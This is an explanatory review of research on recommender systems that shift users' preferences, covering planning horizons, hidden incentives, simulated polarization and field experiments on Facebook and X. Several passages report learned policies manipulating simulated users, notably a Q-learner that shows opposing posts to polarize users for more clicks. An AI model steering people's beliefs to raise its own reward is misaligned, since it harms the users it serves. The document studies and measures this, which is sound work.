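| Objective | Which preferences score each step | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Shows clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment | Yes | Only at the last step |
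| Final reward | The user's at the end | Yes | No |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have developed without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that moment, but the system may not change how they develop | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that moment, for one step only | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
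| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible version of the user must do at least as well as without the system | No | No |

The seemingly obvious remedy of using the initial preferences would also hold people to views they might otherwise outgrow. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measured his preferences, the best policy by those preferences would keep him one.

The constrained objective and unambiguous improvement avoid the bad outcome in both cases, but they are very conservative. Under the constrained objective, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the examples. A feed always has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing. They chose ordinary news because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

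### Why a short horizon is not a safe choice

Shortening the horizon removes the reason to show item B, but it may not stop a recommender from changing users' preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system can learn to increase its reward by changing its environment even when engineers train it to maximize only immediate reward.

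Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender that scores well by predicting clicks accurately. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the training method leads the system to behave as though it weren't there. A myopic method usually hides the incentive to change the audience, but another part of the training process may reveal it.

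They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. The table shows the reward for each move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Cooperating, like showing item B, therefore gives up reward now for a better position later. A program with γ = 0 should always defect, and programs trained with ordinary REINFORCE almost always did.

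The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0. A copy that has been cooperating tends to score higher when the copies are compared, so it is kept and duplicated. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

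Q-learning could fail even without this outer layer of selection. With γ at 0, three of five runs kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly defected right after another defection, when the reward was −0.5, and mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when the reward was 0. Cooperating therefore looked at least as good as defecting, and the program kept cooperating.

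Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. When it put a topic at the top for one type of user, users of that type became more interested in that topic, so preferences shifted under any recommender. Users also came back more often when the top article interested them more. Across 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more shift among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy and less shift among less accurate ones. The simulation is too simple to show how large such an effect would be on a real platform.

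A platform's release process could act as a similar outer layer, although Krueger and colleagues did not test this. Engineers compare many versions of a recommender and keep those that do best on measures such as retention. If each version serves the same users throughout its test, one that happens to shift their preferences in a way that raises these measures is more likely to be kept, even if it was trained to maximize only immediate reward.

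The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it can't benefit from its own earlier moves. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation. A platform could try something similar by judging each version only on users new to it, but it would then also miss any lasting harm.

#### Feedback loops without an incentive

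Preferences can also shift when the objective provides no incentive to shift them. Suppose item C earns 1.05 from the start, and each viewing makes the user less interested in everything else. A myopic recommender chooses C every time because 1.05 is more than item A's 1.0. The user's tastes narrow, but this feedback loop is unintended because the recommender would make the same choices if those tastes stayed fixed. By contrast, a longer-horizon recommender chooses item B only for the rewards that come after the user's taste has changed.

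To test in simulation whether a policy shows an item for its immediate reward or partly because the item shifts the user's preferences, an engineer can hold those preferences fixed and retrain the policy. If the retrained policy still shows the item, the immediate reward explains the choice. Otherwise, the preference shift was part of the item's value to the original policy.

Setting γ to 0 would stop the recommender from choosing B but not C. In the simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), myopic recommenders also shifted users' preferences, though less than reinforcement learning did. Preventing such shifts requires measuring them directly or limiting what the system may show. But a rule against any change would go too far, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and new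 evidence.

### When a longer horizon helps

As with the misleading video A, a short horizon can miss the harm from a change in the user's preferences, whereas a longer one counts the visits lost when the user becomes disillusioned.

The result for item B also changes if some users leave. Suppose 10% of users dislike B enough to leave after the first n steps. Without discounting, B now wins only if the horizon exceeds 3.5n, instead of 2n. If 20% leave, B never wins, because the average reward per original user afterwards is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, which is less than A's 1.0. With these figures, imposing the change lowers total reward over any horizon if it drives away more than one user in six.

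Some preference changes increase total reward only at medium-length horizons. In one example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, the usual choice earns a reward of 1 per step. The alternative, which shifts the user's preferences, earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as its appeal wears off. Its total reward is higher than the usual choice's at horizons of 6 to 15 steps and lower at all others. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to shift the user's preferences, and lengthening it to 20 would remove that incentive.

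Lengthening the horizon can also remove one bad incentive and create another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops showing clickbait when its horizon grows, but can then increase its reward by building an addictive habit in users, which takes longer. They say it is still unclear whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

As evidence of the benefit, they cite Minmin Chen's 2019 talk and say that YouTube successfully tested whether a longer horizon reduces clickbait. The live YouTube tests published that year don't establish this, because none of the reported results measures clickbait.

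### What return visits reveal

A stronger case for long horizons starts from the fact that people sometimes choose in the moment what they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such people, who can spend a long time on a platform and get little from it. In the model, a platform can make changes that steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit. A recommender with a short horizon would count only the rise in engagement, while one with a long enough horizon would also count the loss when users quit.

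Return visits may be better evidence of considered preferences than time spent. Someone halfway through a feed may keep watching because the next video is already in front of them, but the next morning they can decide whether the session was worth repeating. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a model in which the pull of instant gratification fades quickly, while the effect of real value on later visits lasts. The paper proves that the two can be separated under the model's assumptions and tests the method on synthetic data.

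Suppose the pull of gratification halves every day and the effect of value halves every 30 days. After a week, less than 1% of the pull of gratification remains, compared with about 85% of the effect of value. A platform that rewarded visits a week later would reward value almost exclusively.

Habits undermine this reasoning because they are automatic but can last. If someone opens the app at breakfast out of habit, and the habit's strength also halves every 30 days, their visits a week later look the same as those of someone who values the service. More data on return times would not help, because the two effects follow the same pattern. A longer horizon could even make matters worse, because a habit fits the conditions for an incentive very well if building it sacrifices little engagement and it then brings the user back every day.

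The platform could look for evidence that doesn't depend on how long people keep coming back. It could withhold notifications from a random group, since visits that depend on a cue should fall more than deliberate ones. It could also ask people in advance how often they want to use the app, or offer them a daily limit. If many frequent visitors choose a limit well below their actual use, they are visiting more than they want to on reflection. Some habits, such as practicing a language every morning, would pass these tests, and the platform would have no reason to discourage them.

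Even when a user thinks carefully before returning, the visit reflects only what they want now. It can't show whether the documentary fan who came to prefer prank videos would have agreed to that change beforehand.

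## Simulating preference shifts before launch

A new recommender may change users' tastes before the platform can ask whether they welcome the change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such changes before launch. They train a model on old logs to predict how users' preferences respond to what they see, then simulate how the same users would respond to the new policy.

### Inferring preferences from choices

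The logs contain the slates that users saw and the items they chose, but not what they wanted. To bridge this gap, Carroll and colleagues assume a formula for how people choose. They represent a user's preferences, u, and each item, x, as lists of numbers, and the product u·x measures how strongly the user would engage with the item. The chance that the user chooses x is proportional to

(share of the slate taken up by x) · exp(β · u·x)

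The parameter β sets how consistently people pick what suits them. Suppose half of a slate consists of documentaries and half of prank videos, and the user's engagement would be 0.9 with a documentary and 0.3 with a prank video. The user picks a documentary 65% of the time when β is 1 and 92% of the time when β is 4.

The formula can also be used to infer preferences from choices. A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The formula converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next slate, and training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the logged choices. Training uses no data on users' actual preferences, so the network learns whichever preferences best explain the choices, including how those preferences change over time.

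To simulate a new policy, a program repeats four steps:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy produces a slate.
3. The choice formula gives the probability of each choice, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history.

Running the simulation many times for each user shows where the new policy would probably take their preferences. But the old recommender may already have changed those preferences, so a simulation that starts from the present can miss part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a network to infer each user's initial preferences from their later choices. The simulation can then start from those initial preferences, although its predictions were somewhat less accurate.

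### Comparing the result with a "safe" shift

The simulation predicts a shift but can't determine whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few shifts that they consider reasonably safe and measure how far the new policy departs from them, rather than trying to define bad shifts. One is no shift at all, where users keep their initial preferences. Another, which the researchers call the "natural" shift, is the one that would occur if users saw random recommendations.

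Their distance measure compares two scores for the same chosen items, one using the preferences that the policy produced and the other using the safe preferences:

D = Σ E[ uₜ·xₜ − uₜ(safe)·xₜ ]

In their experiments, preferences and items are points on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a policy moves a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and then shows items at 270°. Engagement is then 1, the maximum, so a platform that measured only engagement would record a perfect match. Under the user's initial preferences, the same item scores cos 140°, or −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to D.

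D measures how much better the chosen items suit the new preferences than they suit the safe preferences, not how far preferences have moved. It can be negative if a user's taste changes but the user keeps choosing what they originally liked.

D can serve as a warning, or engineers can subtract it from the reward during training. Because D itself contains engagement, the penalized objective simplifies to a weighted sum:

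maximize Σ E[ uₜ·xₜ + ν₁·u₀·xₜ + ν₂·uₜ(random)·xₜ ]

The first term scores the item by the user's current preferences, the second by their initial preferences, and the third by the preferences they would have had after random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three terms equally, which amounts to taking engagement and subtracting a third of each distance. If random recommendations would have taken the user to 80°, showing the item at 270° to a user who has moved to 270° scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. Showing an item at 130° to a user who is still at 130° scores 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64, so the penalized policy gains nothing by moving the user to 270°.

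### What the policies did to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. The users' preferences started near 130° and gradually shifted toward tastes that their feed made easier to satisfy. The parameter β, which sets how predictably users choose, was highest at 270°, where it was 4, with a smaller peak of 1 at 80°. Users at 270° rarely picked an unsuitable item, so they brought more engagement.

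The myopic policy (γ = 0) and the long-horizon policy (γ = 0.99) used the same algorithm and network, so the comparison of horizons is cleaner than in most of the live tests. The table shows each policy's average total score. The sums differ slightly from the rows because of rounding.

| Policy | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
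|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users eventually chose had no value according to their initial preferences. The policy concentrated users' preferences near 270°. The myopic policy shifted them in the same direction, but less strongly. Random recommendations shifted them in the opposite direction, toward 80°.

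The penalty largely solved this problem, but it reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by 30%, to 8% below the unpenalized myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a commercial platform would probably disagree, since Kuaishou's researchers treat a 0.1% change in watch time as significant. The platform could give the penalty less weight, but preferences would then shift more.

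Users' tastes still changed under the penalized policy. It scored 6.21 by their initial preferences but 5.28 on engagement, and the two would be equal if nobody's preferences had changed. The higher score by initial preferences means users were still choosing items that suited their original tastes.

With the penalty, the longer-horizon policy protected users' initial preferences better than the myopic one, scoring 6.21 against 3.61. A penalized myopic policy is optimized only for how well the next choice suits the safe preferences, so it can't plan to prevent a later shift. In this simulation, the longer horizon was harmful only when the reward didn't account for the policy's effect on preferences.

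### Whether a learned model would notice

The scores in the table use the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform has, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the evaluation with preferences estimated by the network. This raised the score of unpenalized reinforcement learning by initial preferences from −0.08 to 1.28, and its sum from 6.33 to 8.91. The penalized policy still scored well above the unpenalized one, but the estimates made the more harmful policy look safer than it was.

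That error of 2.58 points is about three-quarters of the true 3.36-point difference between the myopic policy and reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues don't report estimated scores for the myopic policies, so it is unclear whether the learned model would have detected the extra shift caused by the longer horizon.

Training against the learned model worked better. The researchers trained both kinds of reinforcement-learning policy entirely on simulated choices from the network, then scored the policies by the users' true preferences. The penalized policy's sum was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized policy.

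Real logs would make the task harder because a platform's logs contain little evidence about feeds unlike its own. The network learned from 7,500 short histories, all from recommenders that chose their slates at random or nearly so. These histories covered users' responses to many kinds of feed, including ones much like the random baseline.

The choice formula is another weak point. In the documentary example, if a user picks documentaries 65% of the time, the implied gap between the two kinds of video is 0.6 when β is 1 but only 0.15 when β is 4, so a mistaken β can make a weak preference look strong. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong formula did little damage and that a worse one also predicted choices less accurately, so engineers have a way to notice the problem. But they acknowledge that different preferences can sometimes predict exactly the same choices, in which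 case engineers can't tell from choices alone which preferences are correct.

The paper states that its environment was chosen because reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences there, and that other environments may not have this property. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulated users lacked. The model's "preferences" are only whatever explains a choice in the moment, so they don't capture what someone wants in the long term. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find and reduce a shift of this kind, but it doesn't measure how common such shifts are.

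### Why random recommendations are a debatable baseline

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare how people's tastes develop under a policy with how they would develop if people could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can observe the second case, so random recommendations are an imperfect substitute. They prevent the system from steering what users see, but they also influence users' tastes.

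A random feed reflects the catalog, so if nine out of ten videos are pranks, the "natural" preferences are those of someone who has watched mostly pranks. A recommender that found the few good documentaries for someone who already loved them could then be penalized for it.

Random content can also polarize people. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes earlier work on a model in which people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. If everyone sees the same randomly chosen items for long enough, the population almost certainly splits into two opposing groups. Under that model, a policy that kept people from polarizing would count as a departure from the safe shift.

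Few people would put up with a random feed for long. In a simulation from Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, all simulated users had left by the 80th random recommendation. A baseline that assumes people keep watching a random feed therefore describes something that would hardly ever happen.

Alternatively, engineers can compare a policy with several baselines, such as a chronological feed, and check whether the conclusion changes. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the four policies ranked in the same order whether the baseline was initial preferences or random recommendations. If two baselines led to different conclusions about a real recommender, engineers would have to decide for themselves which kind of change they consider acceptable.

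### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would learn that polarizing users increases engagement. They use the term "user tampering" for a policy of changing users' opinions to increase their later engagement.

Their causal argument starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so a causal diagram of the system must include interests that the records don't show. Reading recommended articles can change those interests, which then affect later clicks. The interests therefore form a path from recommendations to later clicks, like the user's opinions in the earlier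 diagram. Recording more behavior would not easily remove this path.

The path shows only that tampering is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits tampering if retraining it with users' preferences held fixed would produce different recommendations.

#### The simulation

In their simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. Five types of user differ in how often they click on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts tends to rise, to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way.

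The learner uses Q-learning with γ at 0.999. It has no information about polarization and sees only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked. For left-wing users, it learned a plan with three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it shows mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which reveals the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing posts, even though the user seldom clicks on them.
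- In the second half, it shows mostly left-wing posts to a user who now clicks on them more often.

Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right reversed. Centrists, whose preferences the recommender could not change, mostly got the posts they already preferred. The same pattern appeared with user types not included in training.

To see why this plan works, suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, a figure invented for illustration. Seven such posts would raise that chance from 40% to the 75% maximum.

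| Recommendations so far | Clicks if all posts are left-wing | Clicks if the first seven posts are right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 17.95 |

The second plan falls behind at first, catches up at the 13th recommendation and ends almost 50% ahead. A myopic recommender that already knew this user's leaning would never choose it, because a 10% chance of a click is worse than 40%. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not vary the horizon, so their experiment doesn't show how long a horizon the learner needs to find such a plan.

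#### How much the setting determined the result

The simulation's rules rewarded tampering. Seeing opposing posts could only increase users' clicks on their own side's posts, and no user left out of annoyance. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because a deep neural network might have missed it. The outcome is not surprising given those choices, but the experiment adds evidence that a learner can find such a plan from clicks alone and adapt it to each user's politics.

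The researchers also tested a simple rule that recommends ten posts at random and then sticks with the source that has the highest click rate. It earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They take this to mean that safer policies can perform equally well, and that training produced an unsafe one anyway. But the simple rule also causes some polarization, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, so part of its reward may come from the same effect.

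Sparr built on this work with a different assumption about how opinions change. In his simulation, content far from a user's beliefs still pushes the user away, but content close to those beliefs pulls the user toward it. Users can also lose patience and leave. He trained a deep Q-network to earn clicks and keep users on the platform, and the average shift in belief was small. Users gathered around two moderate positions, one on each side, with fewer at the extremes. They moved to the extremes in large numbers only when Sparr rewarded nothing but clicks on far-left and far-right content.

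The two simulations differ in several other ways, and Sparr's network may have failed to find a more profitable plan. Still, the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researcher assumes people react to opposing views, and a simulation can't establish how real people react.

### Narrower tastes without a plan

Reinforcement learning is not necessary for a recommender to change preferences in a simulation. Dean and Morgenstern prove this for a recommender that does no planning at all. In their model, preferences and items are again directions, and each recommendation moves the user's preferences p a little toward an item q that the user likes:

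new p ∝ p + η·(p·q)·q

If the recommender shows the same item every time, the tangent of the angle between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 + η at each step. The table shows what happens when η is 0.1 and the item is initially a poor match, 60° away from the user's preferences.

| Times shown | Angle between user and item | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 10 | 34° | 0.83 |
| 20 | 14° | 0.97 |
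| 50 | 1° | 1.00 |

Engagement doubled over these 50 steps even though the recommender learned nothing about the user. Any item the user likes even slightly will eventually get almost as much engagement as the best one, so Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximizing engagement is nearly trivial in this model. An engineer who saw only the engagement column might think personalization was improving.

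If the recommender always gives each user the available item closest to their tastes, users with similar tastes converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". Unlike polarization, it can leave the population as a whole diverse while removing the variety within each group. Always recommending the closest item therefore changes users' preferences, even though it seems the most faithful to them.

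In the same model, a recommender can keep a user's taste close to where it started by showing two items equally often in random order, if the taste lies midway between them, 30° from each. This requires a catalog with suitable items on different sides of the user's taste. People in the model also become less impressionable over time. The method also requires knowing the initial taste, and each recommendation used to measure it may change it slightly.

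Other models also produce feedback loops without long-term planning. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) assumes that repeated exposure can strengthen or weaken a user's interest, and identifies conditions under which that interest becomes extreme. The paper calls this effect an echo chamber and distinguishes it from a filter bubble, in which the system only selects a limited range of content. Its simulations use standard bandit algorithms. According to *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), the earlier study found that random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow the process.

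Dean and Morgenstern also cite 2018 simulations by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, in which users had limited knowledge of what they would enjoy and recommendations became more alike. This finding concerns what people see and choose, which can narrow even if their tastes stay the same.

In a similar case in Sparr's thesis, a hand-written rule tried different kinds of content for 25 recommendations and then always showed the kind with the highest click rate. Users' beliefs ended up in seven narrow clusters, even though the rule did not account for future clicks.

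### Language models as simulated users

Agents based on large language models could in principle replace hand-written rules about how people's preferences change. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran such agents on a mock film site. Each agent had a written profile of its tastes, which a language model summarized from a real user's history.

These agents were built to compare recommenders, and the study measures their clicks, views and ratings, but not whether their preferences change. None of the five recommenders uses reinforcement learning, so there is no planning horizon to vary. Zhang and colleagues checked the agents against held-out records of real users' choices rather than a live test. They acknowledge that the agents miss outside influences such as friends and social media, and that language models can hallucinate or repeat themselves.

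To study preference shifts with language-model agents, researchers could train policies that differ only in their discount factor γ, set to 0, 0.9 and 0.99. They could ask the agents, before and after using each policy, what they want to watch. A control group of agents with no feed would show how much the answers vary anyway. But a language model may have learned how people write about changing their minds, which could differ from how their tastes change over months of viewing. Before trusting the result, researchers would need to show that the agents' tastes shift in the same direction and by about the same amount as those of real people who saw the same recommendations.

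## Evidence of preference shifts in real users

A simulation can only show how preferences would shift if people responded the way its designer assumed. Experiments on real people are better evidence, but they don't all measure the same thing. Someone who watches prank videos every evening may be dissatisfied and wish the feed offered something else. They may open the app out of habit. Or they may want prank videos more than they used to, which is the only one of the three that is a preference shift.

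Researchers can detect dissatisfaction with a single survey. To detect habit, they have to change how much people use an app and see what happens afterwards. To detect a preference shift, they have to compare what people want after receiving different recommendations, ideally assigned at random.

### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

Some services show users a predicted rating before they choose. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether recommendations affect how much people like what they then consume. In two of the experiments, participants rated television programs, and their ratings moved toward the displayed recommendation, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The effect was linear over a range of distortions, so a prediction that was twice as far off moved ratings about twice as far.

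Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If each extra star in the displayed prediction raises a user's own rating by 0.3 stars, someone who would have given a program 3 stars gives it 3.3 after seeing a prediction of 4. The measured error is then 0.7 stars instead of 1, and the system trains on the inflated rating.

In a later study by the same group, each extra star displayed in a song's recommendation also raised participants' willingness to pay for the song by 10% to 15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School.

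These experiments are good evidence that a recommendation can change how people value an item at the time. They are weaker evidence of a preference shift, because a high rating is also information, and people may reasonably pay more for a song they expect to be good. They also don't show whether people's tastes had changed a month later.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used two interventions to study habit in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. Allcott and colleagues also describe the experiment in a later policy brief.

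The first intervention was a temporary incentive to use social media less. Part of the reduction persisted after the incentive ended. Use would have returned to normal if it depended only on what people wanted that day, so the persistence suggests that using social media today makes people more likely to use it later. It could reflect a preference shift as well as habit, since some participants may have discovered that they preferred other ways to spend their time.

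The second intervention let people limit their future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. People who used social media as much as they intended would have no reason to set a limit that cut their use, so the reduction suggests a self-control problem in which people use social media more than they plan to.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data. They also found evidence that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so asking users whether they have a habit would probably miss some habits.

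This weakens the case for treating return visits as considered choices, because a retention reward counts unwanted visits along with the ones people value. But Allcott and colleagues did not compare recommenders, so their results don't show how much of the habit comes from the ranking of posts and how much from notifications, friends or the phone itself. The limits also suggest that many people were using social media more without wanting to, which is different from coming to want it more.

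### Experiments that found no change in political attitudes

Most large experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes. Political attitudes differ from tastes in videos, but researchers have tested ways to measure them, and a lasting change in them would matter to people besides the user.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But over up to three months, the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization,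 meaning hostility toward the opposing party.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme when they mostly see posts they agree with. It cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the experiment detected no change in eight measures of their attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

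Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and used videos and recommendations collected from YouTube. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total. In three, participants answered questions about their views, then came back a week later to watch a first video and choose what to watch next from four suggestions at a time. A balanced system suggested two videos from each side, while a slanted one suggested three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not.

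The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme, again with no substantial effect.

These sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. If people chose at random, the slanted system would lead them to another video from the same side in three of every four choices instead of two, a difference of about one video in a session of five. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out effects of long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. They also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges toward balanced news changed what these people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

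### Experiments that did find a change

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed X's feed without the company's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds in real time. A language model checked political posts for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

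After three days with the normal feed, some participants saw fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more. Each group had its own control group. The researchers then asked people to rate their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
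| Change in warmth toward the other party | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect on their experience, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

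The experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel about their opponents within a week. The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment does not show that X's own ranking has this effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for an average of seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching it on and off.

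The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed. Positive numbers for attitudes mean more conservative views.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policies and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
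| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts belonging to conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. When the ranked feed was switched on, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%, and the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 20% to 25%. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change.

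The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. These differences make it plausible that what people saw changed their views. However, the results are specific to X in 2023, and another platform's ranking might favor different content.

### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week, while Guess and colleagues found none after as long as three months, so time alone can't explain the difference. What the experimenters changed probably matters more. Removing 91% of hostile posts is a strong and narrow intervention. Switching to a chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects could partly cancel out.

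Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that people's opinions on current events changed but, like the Meta researchers, found no change in partisanship or affective polarization. Party loyalty is probably harder to change in a few weeks than an opinion about a recent news story. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings toward the other party, but they targeted the kind of post most likely to affect those feelings.

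Earlier exposure to the ranked feed may explain why switching the ranking off had no effect on either company's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who were new to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Someone who returns to a chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they follow. At the end of the experiment, people who had been switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

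If the ranking has already changed whom people follow, an experiment that switches it off for some users compares two groups that it has influenced, so finding no difference between them doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* had a similar complication, because the recommender had learned from what people did during the intervention.

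This explanation is plausible but not proven. Users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as having a stronger desire for control. Gauthier and colleagues also did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, so the experiment can't show directly whether changes in their opinions would have lasted.

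The other experiments provide little more evidence about persistence. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended and still detected the warmer or colder feelings toward the other party, but not the effects on anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling. A better test would put both groups on the same feed and survey them again months later, much as Google did in its study of how people learn to ignore ads.

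### Which of these changes are preference shifts

The changed policy priorities on X fit the definition of a preference shift fairly well, since seeing different posts changed how people ranked the issues they wanted government to address. The changed opinions about Ukraine's president may instead reflect changed beliefs, for example about how the war was going. Following a new activist could reflect either a new interest or the discovery of someone the user would always have liked, as in the chess video example.

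None of these experiments shows that a platform gains from the shift, so they do not establish whether a recommender would have an incentive to cause it. Engagement on X rose along with conservative opinions, but the ranked feed also showed posts with several times as many likes, which could have raised engagement even if no one's opinions had changed. Showing both groups the same posts would help separate these explanations.

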